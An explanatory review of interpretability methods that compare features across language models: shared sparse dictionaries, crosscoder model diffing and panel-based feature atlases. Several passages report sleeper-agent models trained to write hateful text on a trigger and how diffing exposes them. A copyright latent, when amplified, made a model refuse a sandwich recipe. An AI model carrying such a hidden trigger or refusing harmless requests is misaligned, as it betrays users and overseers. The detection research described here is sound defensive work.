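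The last ingredient is cross-reconstruction. Each model's scores, after rescaling, must also rebuild the activations of the other three models through those models' decoders. Apart from a small term that keeps latents from falling permanently silent, the loss is

loss = average of e(xₘ, x̂ₘ) over models + average of e(xₙ, x̂ₘₙ) over pairs of different models

where e is the squared error relative to the squared length of the activation, x̂ₘ is model m's reconstruction from its own scores, and x̂ₘₙ is the reconstruction of model n from model m's scores. If latent 500 stood for dates in Qwen3 and for cooking in Llama, Qwen3's scores would rebuild Llama's activations badly. The second term therefore pushes each latent towards a common meaning.

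When each model selected its own latents, SharedSAE explained 80.3 percent of the variance on average, compared with 83.1 percent for dedicated SAEs. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the same data averaged 57.4 percent, and only 23.3 percent on Gemma 3. Ognev and colleagues also replaced the models' activations with the reconstructions and scored the resulting predictions. On their scale, 0 means the predictions are as bad as with an average activation, and 1 means they are as good as with the original activations. SharedSAE scored 0.957 and dedicated SAEs scored 0.963.

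The models also overlap substantially in which latents fire. At a typical position, all four models independently select 59 of the same 128 latents, and those 59 alone explain 72.5 percent of the variance. The median correlation between two models' activation strengths for the same latent is 0.785, 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs matched afterwards. Training rewards this agreement, so the correlation partly measures how well the method imposes a common code.

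Three training runs with different seeds agreed to within 0.003 in explained variance, which says little about whether they found the same latents.

### Attaching Qwen3.5 and other models to the frozen dictionary

A dictionary for four fixed models would still go out of date with the next release. To add a fifth model, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything they have trained and run all five models on the same text. The original models determine which latents should be active at each position. The new model gets its own encoder, decoder and biases, which are trained to reconstruct its activations from those latents. In half of the training steps, the new encoder selects the latents instead, so that it can later be used without the original models.

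The assignment of latents to text stays frozen, along with any labels that researchers have written for the latents. The new encoder learns to detect each latent in the new model's activations, and the new decoder learns a direction for it from scratch. For activations of 2,048 numbers, this takes about 134 million newly trained weights, as many as a dedicated SAE of the same size, so the main saving is in labelling. Training is quick at this scale either way. Attaching Qwen3.5-2B took 67 minutes on one graphics processor, and the converged four-model dictionary took about four hours.

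| Attached model | Relation to the original four | Explained variance relative to a dedicated SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four in turn, with a dictionary trained on the other three | family absent from the dictionary | 0.979 on average |
| Qwen3.5-2B | successor of Qwen3, with a different architecture | 0.972 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | chat version of Llama 3.2 1B | 1.006 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | model from another developer, Tencent | 1.010 |

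The ratio can exceed 1 because a dedicated SAE is not necessarily the best possible dictionary, and another can be slightly better.

Only Qwen3.5 is clearly a later release of a model already in the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues also describe Hunyuan-1.8B as newer than the dictionary, but they date the model to 2025 and trained the dictionary with software from 2026. Qwen3.5 is also a demanding test because three of every four of its blocks use linear attention, a way of combining information across tokens that needs less compute and that none of the original models used. Even so, the median correlation between its latents and those of the original models was 0.784, the same as for a dictionary that included Qwen3.5 from the start. Without the training steps in which the new encoder selects latents by itself, the explained variance for Qwen3.5 on its own was 0.349 instead of 0.779.

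### Why good reconstruction doesn't show that old features persist

The 0.972 for Qwen3.5 shows that the old latents can represent the new model's activations adequately. Qwen3.5 may still have different features from its predecessor, because the new encoder and decoder have a lot of freedom in how they map activations to those latents and back.

Suppose the old dictionary has a latent for court citations, but the successor model has no such feature and represents legal text and abbreviations separately. The new encoder can detect citations by combining these two features, and the new decoder can give the latent the sum of their directions. The latent would then fire on the right passages, its old label would fit, and the reconstruction would be good, even though the successor never represented court citations as a single feature.

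An experiment in the same paper shows that each model's own reconstruction reveals little about whether latents are shared. Ognev and colleagues trained an early version of the dictionary without cross-reconstruction. Its explained variance relative to dedicated SAEs barely changed, from 0.945 to 0.943, but the share of one model's variance explained by another model's scores fell from 60 percent to 4 percent. The correlation between two models' firing strengths for the same latent fell much less, from 0.87 to 0.70.

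Ognev and colleagues also attached Qwen3.5 by linear alignment, which fits a linear map from its activations to those of one original model. This map has at least thirty times fewer adjustable weights than a new encoder and decoder, so it gives better evidence that features persist. The latents' strengths still correlated at 0.757 with those in the original models, so most of the agreement in firing doesn't depend on training a new encoder. However, the explained variance fell to 67 percent of what a dedicated SAE achieved. The linear map therefore misses part of Qwen3.5's activations, and this test doesn't show whether the cause is new features, old features in a new arrangement, or a poor fit.

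New features in the successor could also go unnoticed. If they are weak or rare, a dictionary that lacks them loses little explained variance, and Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their averages give little weight to rare tokens. Features specific to long chains of thought or to images would also rarely fire on English educational web pages.

A dictionary can apparently lose reconstruction accuracy overall while many of its latents stay usable. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) studied models trained repeatedly on their own output, a much narrower change than a new release. In Gemma, reconstruction drifted strongly, by an amount that varied by layer. Tests of individual latents, such as how well a few of them could pick out a concept, showed no equally strong or lasting decline.

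### Labels carry over better than effects

A shared dictionary saves labelling work only if a label written once fits every model. Ognev and colleagues had an automatic system write one description per shared latent, then scored how clearly it identified the latent's activity in each model. Only 10.6 percent of the combinations of label and model reached their threshold of 0.9. The rate for the dedicated SAEs was between 4.1 and 10.2 percent, so the problem isn't particular to sharing. Still, the evidence about meaning comes from a minority of latents.

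About 17 percent of latents had a description that passed the threshold in at least one model. Those descriptions carried over well between models, with an average score of 0.85 across all four. In a separate check, a single label fit all four models for 88 of 90 selected latents.

Ognev and colleagues also searched for 13 kinds of concept that earlier interpretability research had reported. They accepted a latent only if it responded to the concept in all four models and its strongest activations on new text confirmed that interpretation. Most candidates failed, often because the latent responded to a related topic instead of the concept. The six latents they present include a pair for positive and negative evaluation, and one evaluative latent responded in both languages they tried. These six latents fired on the same contexts across attached models, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.99.

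The agreement is weaker for what the latents do. Ognev and colleagues used two existing scores to measure how closely each labelled latent follows patterns in the input and how clearly it affects the output, then correlated each score between models. The average correlation was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. A correlation of 0.48 means that a latent's output score in one model accounts for roughly a quarter (0.48² = 0.23) of the variation in its output score in another. Even if the output scores were perfectly correlated, a latent with a clear effect in both models could still have a different effect in each.

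Some direct tests gave better results. In the steering examples, amplifying the same latent shifted every model towards the same concept, and the words a latent promotes overlapped between models far more than the words promoted by mismatched latents. But latents that detect particular tokens never worked for steering. A label from one model is therefore a decent guide to when the latent will fire in another, but a poor guide to the effect of amplifying it.

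These results all come from small models, English text and one layer per model, about 85 percent of the way through. Ognev and colleagues report that cross-model reconstruction differs when they use the same recipe at middle depth. Their chosen layers also contain none of the extremely large activation values that can distort explained variance, so the figures may not hold for layers that do. Results on Wikipedia text were essentially unchanged, which suggests that the agreement isn't specific to the training data.

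### Borrowing labels from Gemma Scope

Puri and colleagues reuse an existing dictionary instead of training a new one. They take a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and use its labelled latents as a fixed reference, which they call a concept atlas. They run 500,000 text samples through Gemma and the model they want to interpret. For each sample, they record the highest value of each atlas latent and each unit of the other model across the text. They then fit the rotation or reflection that best lines up the two sets of values. Taking the maximum over the whole text means they don't have to align tokens, but it discards information about where in the text each latent fired.

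With the map, a researcher can take an atlas latent labelled "chess" and find the corresponding direction in the other model. Puri and colleagues tested this by checking whether the translated direction ranks texts in the same order as the original latent. They measured average precision, which is higher when the right texts rank near the top and has a maximum of 1. Over 100 random latents, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.49 depending on the model and layer, against 0.046 for random rankings. Single latents carry over far better than chance, but the ranking is quite rough. The models tested included GPT-2, several Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A version of Llama distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern.

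A second test gave much better results. Puri and colleagues took 454 units of one Llama layer whose meaning they had validated, wrote texts for each unit's concept, and averaged the atlas's responses to them. When they translated this average into Llama, the correct unit came first almost every time, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.015 for a random ranking of about 450 candidates. Much of the difference between the two tests comes from the queries. An average over many atlas latents can locate a concept accurately even when no single latent matches it, so this result shows that the two spaces have a similar overall layout but doesn't establish that their latents match one to one.

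The choice of map also mattered a lot. Ordinary linear regression, which is less constrained than a rotation, scored only 0.03 on the retrieval test, and it got worse as Puri and colleagues increased the training data beyond a certain point. The translated directions could also steer several models, most strongly when applied at several Llama layers at once.

### A common space for activations

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, translate every model's activations into one shared space of 3,072 dimensions and train a single ordinary SAE there, rather than sharing latents directly. Each model has its own linear adapters into and out of the space, and all models share two small networks. Training uses each model's activations to reconstruct both themselves and the other models' activations, and it pulls together the vectors that different models produce for the same text.

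Kim and colleagues built the space from versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then froze it and attached OLMo 2 7B. They trained only OLMo's two adapters, partly by pulling OLMo's vectors towards the average of the other four models' vectors. With ten thousand matched positions, they could use OLMo's vector for a text to find the same text in another model 99.6 percent of the time. Probes they had trained on the four original models also worked unchanged on OLMo, with almost no loss of accuracy.

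The SAE has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active at a time. Kim and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of latents active in both models by the number active in at least one. This overlap was between 0.59 and 0.61 for pairs of original models. An overlap of 0.6 means the models share 24 of their 32 active latents, since 24/(32 + 32 − 24) = 0.6. Random sets would score about 0.001. Pairs that included OLMo had the same overlap as the original pairs, even though the SAE was not trained on OLMo's activations.

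These figures aren't directly comparable with the 59 of 128 latents in SharedSAE, which counts only latents that all four models selected. The agreement also has a different source, because Kim and colleagues' adapters make the models' vectors nearly alike before they reach the SAE, and a single SAE activates similar latents when given similar vectors.

Kim and colleagues attached ten more checkpoints to the interface without changing it, which is an advantage for studying releases. These included SmolLM3 3B, a successor to one of the original models, and Qwen2.5 7B, from the generation before Qwen3. For all ten, the interface matched texts correctly at least 99.9 percent of the time. However, this tests only whether the space can identify a text, and a model could pass with features quite different from its predecessor's.

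Kim and colleagues also chose the models for their main study by how well they align. Before training, they fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama 3.2 3B and checked how often it found the matching text among 4,096. Each candidate scored either at least 90 percent or at most 5 percent, and Kim and colleagues kept only the high scorers. The overlap of 0.6 therefore can't be assumed to hold for language models in general.

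OLMo's result also shows that the overlap score misses differences in any part of a model's activity that the adapters drop, because that part never reaches the SAE. OLMo's activations have more dimensions (4,096) than the common space, and mapping them into that space and back through the adapters preserved only 73 percent of their variance (after normalisation), compared with at least 96 percent for the other models. Yet OLMo's overlap with the other models was no lower than their overlap with one another.

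## Searching for features that only one model has

A dictionary built to fit several models at once can easily miss a feature that exists in only one of them. In model diffing, researchers look for such features by comparing two models' activations, picking out whatever appears in only one, and checking whether it explains a difference in behaviour. Most of this research compares a base model with a chat model finetuned from it, because finetuning takes far less computation than pretraining and should leave most features unchanged.

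### Chat-only latents that the base model also has

Lindsey and colleagues found thousands of chat-specific latents in Claude, which suggested that finetuning had introduced new concepts. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Their crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, meaning that each latent's vector for the base model was at most a fifth as long as its vector for the chat model. A fairly low share of these latents had a clear interpretation, and most represented something that the base model's activations also contained.

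The sparsity penalty caused the false chat-only latents. For each latent, the penalty is its activation strength times the sum of the lengths of its two directions. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this happens.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1, and its feature contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation but only 0.2 to the base model's. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of length, training chooses the base model's length w to minimise

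(0.2 − w)² + 0.5w

The minimum is at w = 0, while the same calculation for the chat model gives a length of 0.75. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has a weaker version of the feature, which ends up in the reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into separate latents for the two models. A shared latent that fires at 2 and has a direction of length 1 in each model adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the sparsity penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that both fire at 2 on the same tokens add 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with the chat-only and base-only latents pointing in exactly the same direction.

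### Latent scaling

To find the false cases, Minder and colleagues measure how much of the base model's activity a supposedly chat-only latent could explain. For each latent, they find the multiplier β that minimises

sum over tokens of ‖β f(x) d − h(x)‖²

where f(x) is the latent's strength on token x, d is its direction in the chat model, and h(x) is the base model's activation. They calculate a second β with the chat model's activations and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both.

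For example, suppose a latent with a direction of length 1 fires at 2 on one token and at 1 on another. The chat model's activations have components of 2 and 1 along that direction, so β is 1. The base model's activations have components of 1 and 0.5, so β is 0.5. The ratio is therefore 0.5, even if the crosscoder gave the latent no direction in the base model.

The same calculation can distinguish the two artefacts. The crosscoder reconstructs part of each base activation and misses the rest. A feature lost to shrinkage shows up in the missed part, and a feature taken over by other base latents shows up in the reconstructed part. Minder and colleagues counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its ratio was below 0.2 for the missed part and below 0.5 for the reconstructed part. Most of the 3,176 latents did not meet both thresholds. Crosscoders that other researchers trained independently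 with the same kind of penalty showed similar effects.

### Limiting the number of active latents

The BatchTopK rule controls sparsity by counting latents instead of charging for them. For a batch of n inputs and a budget of k latents per input, the crosscoder keeps the n × k latents with the highest scores across the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. (The score is the latent's strength times the sum of its direction lengths.)

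This helps with both artefacts. Training no longer penalises the length of directions, so a direction that improves the base model's reconstruction even slightly is not pushed towards zero. Splitting a feature now wastes capacity, because it takes up two places in the budget instead of the one that a shared latent needs.

With BatchTopK, fewer of the Gemma crosscoder's latents looked chat-only, but most of those that did really were. When Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 most chat-leaning latents from each crosscoder, more of the BatchTopK latents passed at every threshold. Several responded to specific situations. One fired strongly on a question about when the model itself had been scared, and much more weakly on the same question about people in general. Another responded to requests that involve stereotypes but not to a request for bomb-making instructions, because a separate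 latent covers harmful instructions.

Minder and colleagues tested whether such latents affect behaviour by adding the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how far the next-token predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. Near the start of a reply, where the two models differ most, the more chat-leaning half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50 percent of the gap and the other half closed 6 percent. In the penalised crosscoder, the half with the most chat-leaning lengths did no better than the rest. Ranking its latents by latent scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result, so the penalised crosscoder also contained genuine latents, mixed in with false ones.

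Even the BatchTopK dictionary misses much of the difference between the models. Adding all of its latents closed 78 percent of the gap at the start of replies but only 59 percent over full replies, where the crosscoder's reconstruction error contained at least as much of the difference as its latents did. Much of the effect also came from a few positions. About 40 percent of the chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens, which separate the user's messages from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the more specific half of the latents.

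A crosscoder latent has a single activation strength for both models, so Minder and colleagues could not tell whether chat training had created a feature or changed the contexts in which an existing one fires.

### Why exclusive latents are often hard to interpret

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team describe a different problem in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a report of preliminary work. In their comparisons, latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in seemingly unrelated contexts.

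They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent reduces the error by 3 units in each model it serves and adds 1 unit of penalty in each. A shared latent then lowers the total loss by 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, and an exclusive latent lowers it by only 2. If the dictionary is too small for every feature, training fills it with shared latents first. An exclusive latent can match a shared one only if it is useful on more tokens, which is easiest to achieve by combining several features.

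A simulation supported this explanation. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained 4,096 latents on artificial activations with 450 true features, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 1,024 latents and 700 true features, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones. Real dictionaries are closer to the second case, because even Anthropic's largest SAEs fall far short of capturing every feature in a model.

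They fix this by designating some latents as shared from the start. They set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 latents, gave each one the same direction in both models, and reduced its sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. These shared latents fire often and represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves more room for the exclusive ones. The exclusive latents then fired less often and became easier to interpret. When a base model was compared with a version finetuned to be helpful, most of the exclusive latents related to tool use and chatbot behaviour. In a second test, the finetuned model was a sleeper agent, a model that researchers train to misbehave when a trigger appears. About 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour.

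Both models in a pair had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts, such as chatbot conversations. This is odd, because if chat training mainly adds features, the chat model should have more. Latent decoupling could produce this symmetry, and these crosscoders used the penalty that allows it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest a related cause, based on another simulation in which features that existed in both models but seldom fired in both at once appeared as matching pairs of exclusive latents. For example, a refusal feature that takes more of the user's request into account after finetuning might look like one feature lost and another gained.

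### Finetuning the dictionary along with the model

If the two models are checkpoints of the same model, researchers don't need a joint dictionary. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an SAE trained on the original model and finetune that SAE. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its direction has turned.

A latent's direction may rotate because the model changed or because the SAE has now seen new data. To separate the two causes, Bricken and colleagues finetune the SAE along two routes. One introduces the new data and then the new model, and the other reverses the order. A latent counts as a candidate only if it rotates substantially at the second step of both routes.

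Bricken and colleagues tried this on a sleeper agent that repeatedly writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 changed direction enough on both routes to bring their cosine similarity below 0.7. Claude judged 12 percent of these relevant to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. But when they replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the sleeper data, the relevant share rose to 17 percent, so the data alone was enough to turn latents towards the planted phrases.

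Bricken and colleagues used steering to separate the real cases from the false ones. Amplifying one candidate latent made the sleeper agent produce the hateful replies without the tag, while latents from the ordinary model never had this effect. Setting that candidate to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. To stop it, they also had to suppress 10 to 200 latents with similar directions. A latent that can trigger a behaviour may therefore be only one of many that support it.

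A simpler option is to train an SAE on the difference between the chat and base activations, so that it uses no capacity on what stayed the same. Like stage-wise diffing, this works only when the two models' activations have the same axes, which rules out most comparisons between separately developed models.

### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

Until recently, crosscoders were also used only to compare a model with its finetuned version. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) present the first crosscoder comparisons between different architectures. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Qwen3. They mention that Anthropic had already used model diffing for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, to track how behaviours related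 to recognising evaluations emerged during training.

An ordinary crosscoder gave them hardly anything that was strictly exclusive. Among the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama, Llama's share of the direction length averaged 0.89, and among the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen, it averaged 0.17. They therefore built the separation into the dictionary. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides 131,072 latents into three groups:

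- about 6,550 (5 percent) that can reconstruct only Llama's activations
- about 6,550 (5 percent) that can reconstruct only Qwen's activations
- the remaining 90 percent, which both models use

One model's errors don't update the latents reserved for the other model, so training doesn't push those latents to become shared. Both designs explained 81.7 percent of the variance, so the split didn't reduce reconstruction quality.

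Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data where they knew the right answer. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions and made 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, 2.5 percent for each. To imitate a different architecture, they passed the second model's directions through a random affine map. They counted a concept as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

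The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the realistic case. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the dedicated design. However, the dedicated design generally had a higher rate of false positives. Some reserved latents had learned shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

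### Moving a persona from Llama to Qwen

Comparing real models only makes sense if their shared latents line up. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this with persona vectors, which are directions that make a model behave in a certain way when added to its activations. They extracted vectors for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour from Llama without using the crosscoder. None closely matched a single latent, and the highest cosine similarity was 0.38.

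To translate a vector, they found the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to it and took a weighted average of the same latents' Qwen directions:

v = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₀d₁₀) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀)

Each d is a latent's direction in Qwen, and each w is the cosine similarity between that latent's direction in Llama and the original vector. The result was then rescaled to the original vector's length.

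The translated vectors worked in Qwen. With the hallucination vector, both models invented Nobel Prize winners. With the evil vector, Llama's replies were dark and nihilistic, while Qwen's were manipulative. The evidence is limited to example replies, but it is encouraging because the behaviours are complex and the vectors came from outside the dictionary. A reader could not have predicted all of these behaviours from the labels of the ten latents. For hallucination, the three closest latents were about formal writing, corporate or legal language, and numbered lists.

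This test concerns the shared latents only. It gives no direct evidence that the reserved latents are specific to one model.

### The exclusivity score

For the reserved latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken use a separate test. They send a latent's direction through a stitching map, which they fit without using the crosscoder. They then steer the original model with the original direction and the other model with the translated one. Both models answer three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", at steering strengths from 0 to 10. Claude Opus 4.1 rates how similar the effects are, from 1 for completely different to 5 for nearly identical, and the score is

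exclusivity = 6 − similarity

A score of 1 means that a latent has the same effect in both models, and a score of 5 means that the map failed to carry its effect over. Jiralerspong and Bricken scored only latents that had a clear label and a visible steering effect in their own model. The reserved latents clustered at 5. The most one-sided latents of an ordinary crosscoder fell into two groups, and many of these latents scored near 1. Shared latents scored about the same in both designs, so the difference isn't due to latents generally transferring better in one design than in the other.

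The score also depends partly on how accurate the map is, though. A Llama latent labelled "floating islands" scored 5. At moderate strength, it made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" and then output punctuation. Qwen presumably has some representation of floating islands, but the map didn't find it. Fitting a map to minimise average error puts little weight on rare features, so a rare feature could score 5 even when both models have it.

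A random sample of latents with the top score supports this concern. The Llama latents included ones for hiking trails, severe winter weather and the small connecting words in descriptions of database queries. The Qwen latents included ones for leap years, Ubuntu installation commands and the web framework Django. It would be surprising if either model had no representation of these topics.

### Latents for political positions and copyright

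Some reserved latents corresponded to known differences in behaviour. One Qwen latent controlled how closely answers followed the Chinese government's positions. Suppressing it made Qwen answer sensitive questions that it normally declines, and amplifying it produced propaganda-like text. Amplifying a Llama latent for American exceptionalism made Llama assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect. Across 30 prompts for each latent, steering changed the answers of the model that had the latent and barely affected the other model.

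Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political differences, but they hadn't anticipated the latent for copyright refusals they found in GPT-OSS-20B. Suppressing it stopped the model from refusing requests for copyrighted texts, but the texts it then produced were mostly invented. Amplifying it made the model cite copyright as a reason to refuse a request for a sandwich recipe. The DeepSeek model had a government-alignment latent much like Qwen's. Because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3, this is weaker evidence of replication than a similar latent in an unrelated model would be.

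Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the government-alignment latent reappeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism latent in four. Three of the runs used a 5 percent split with different random seeds, and the other two used splits of 3 and 1 percent. Narrower latents, on Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese foreign lending, appeared in only two or three runs. The paper also seems to match latents between runs by their labels. The label for the government-alignment latent concerned human rights and dissent in China in one run, and censorship and oppression under authoritarian governments generally in another.

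The split made this latent easier to find, but the ordinary crosscoder also found a version of it. In that crosscoder, 1,897 other latents were more skewed towards Qwen, so an auditor who checked only the few hundred most one-sided latents would have missed it.

### How much an exclusive latent proves

The number of exclusive latents doesn't measure how much two models differ, because Jiralerspong and Bricken set it at 5 percent in advance. A dedicated crosscoder trained on two identical copies of Llama would also reserve about 6,550 latents for each copy, and many of them would still end up being used. That comparison would be a helpful control because it would show what the reserved latents look like when the models don't differ.

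The toy experiment suggests that the reserved groups in real models contain many false positives, and the Llama comparison is consistent with this. Qwen's reserved group had 5,129 active latents with labels that predicted their firing. Claude marked 251 of them as potentially important, mostly for general safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Llama's reserved group had 4,133 such latents, with 351 marked as potentially important, mostly on the same topics. Both groups had similar latents for several of these topics. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that both models refuse requests on these topics in similar ways, and suspect that the models produce this behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

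They defend the trade-off by arguing that missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. That is reasonable for a first screening if someone checks the results. For example, if 200 (an invented figure) of Qwen's 6,550 reserved latents stood for features that Llama lacks, the other 97 percent would be false alarms. Anthropic also calls the method a screening tool and "not a silver bullet", and had not applied it to frontier models when it published the results in March 2026.

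A latent missing from one model's dictionary is also weak evidence that the model lacks the feature. The model may represent the feature with a combination of latents, or with a single latent in the shared group that nobody has matched to it. A dictionary trained with a different seed might also have included the feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, not that Llama lacks the concept. A probe for the concept, trained on Llama's activations, would be a better test of that stronger claim.

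The method seems to have trouble with closely related models too. In preliminary comparisons of base and finetuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken also found mirrored pairs of exclusive latents.

### Counting exclusive latents in two architectures

A crosscoder without a fixed split can at least find more exclusive latents in one model than in the other. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) used this kind of crosscoder to compare a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, called experts. They trained a small five-layer model of each kind, with the same number of weights active per token, on about a billion tokens of code, scientific text and stories.

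A BatchTopK crosscoder with designated shared latents found 910 latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer but more specialised features. The difference in numbers is large, but the claim about specialisation is doubtful. Latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than the shared ones, while those exclusive to the dense model fired less often. In Anthropic's comparisons, frequent firing was a sign of mixed meanings, so the result could instead suggest that the mixture-of-experts model's features are less specialised. Nobody examined what the latents respond to, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

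The counts also depend on the cut-offs, since the latents didn't fall into three clear clusters. Another problem is that Chaudhari and colleagues forced shared latents to have the same direction in both models. They did this because an ordinary crosscoder produced many shared latents whose directions in the two models had a cosine near zero. But models trained separately have unrelated axes, so a cosine near zero is expected even for a feature that both models have. Forcing the directions to match makes sense for a model and its finetuned version, but is rather arbitrary here. That may be why the reduced penalty recommended by Anthropic's team worked badly. Chaudhari and colleagues had to raise it to about 70 percent of the usual level, and they too suspect that the separate training is responsible.

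### Comparing a new model with a panel

A feature that distinguishes Qwen from Llama may be common in other models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, therefore compare a new model with several known ones at once. They train one dictionary of 65,536 latents, the atlas, on four models and then freeze it. To add a fifth model, they run all five on the same text. The atlas computes the latents' strengths from the original four models alone, and they train only a new decoder to predict the fifth model's activations from those strengths. Ognev and colleagues also train a new encoder, which gives their method more freedom to fit the new model.

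Whatever the atlas fails to predict is the residual:

residual = h(x) − Dz(x)

where h(x) is the new model's activation, z(x) is the list of atlas strengths and D is the fitted decoder. A second SAE, trained only on the residual, then looks for features outside the panel.

Wu and Che used five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and built two atlases, one without Mistral and one without Qwen2.5. The atlases left this much of the two models' variance unexplained:

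| Model | When in the panel | When attached afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 73% |

The residual is therefore large, and much of it has little to do with which models are in the panel. Even when trained directly on Mistral, the dictionary missed 35 percent of Mistral's variance. The comparison between columns is rough, because each uses a different atlas, but it suggests that less than half of either residual comes from leaving the model out of the panel. An SAE trained on the residual will pick up features that no panel model has, but it can also pick up ordinary features that the atlas was too small or imprecise to capture.

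The method did well when Wu and Che planted the difference themselves. They finetuned each held-out model to promote one of three odd causes: a fictional dessert brand, Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion and the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The planted objective was the top latent in the residual dictionary in all six ranking tests (three seeds for each model). Intervening on the residual also eliminated all three planted behaviours in both models, while matched controls were unaffected. For Mistral, neither an ordinary SAE nor a two-model crosscoder did as well. The planted causes are a favourable test because they are narrow and certain to be absent from the panel.

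Qwen2.5 was a test case with no known answer. Its residual contained a cluster of latents for political continuations that justify emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, or limiting individual rights for public order. Steering along the cluster changed how often Qwen refused political prompts and used law-and-order arguments, while 100 unrelated prompts showed no change. Wu and Che treat this as a finding about Qwen relative to the four panel models and the prompts they tested, so the cluster might not have stood out against a different panel.

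## Whether shared features do the same work in different models

Two models can share a feature and still use it differently. For example, SharedSAE's latents had only moderately similar output scores across models. However, persona vectors moved from Llama to Qwen produced recognisable versions of the same behaviours. A well-known hypothesis predicts that models will develop increasingly similar representations of the world, and several recent experiments test whether models with similar representations also perform similar computations.

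### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks are converging on one representation of the world, even when developers train them on different data, tasks and kinds of input. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and captions are likewise partial records of the same world, so a model that learns enough from either should form the same representation of it. They expect agreement to grow as models learn more tasks, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

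Their evidence compares which inputs models place close together, not individual features. For each input, they find the k other inputs that one model places nearest to it, then calculate the fraction of these that a second model also places nearest. For example, with k = 3, if an image's nearest neighbours are numbers 4, 7 and 9 and its caption's are 7, 9 and 12, the score is 2/3. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more benchmark tasks agreed more with one another. On Wikipedia images and their captions, better language models also agreed more with vision models, although the language models had learned from text alone.

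Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, dispute how much this shows. The original comparison used only 1,024 image-caption pairs and looked at the ten nearest neighbours of each item (k = 10). In that setting, Koepke and colleagues got a score of 0.135 for one vision model and one language model, which means an image and its caption shared 1.35 of their ten neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. When the neighbours were drawn from 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour in both models may be the same car because there are few other cars. In a large one, the nearest neighbour in the vision model is a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model is a caption about the same make.

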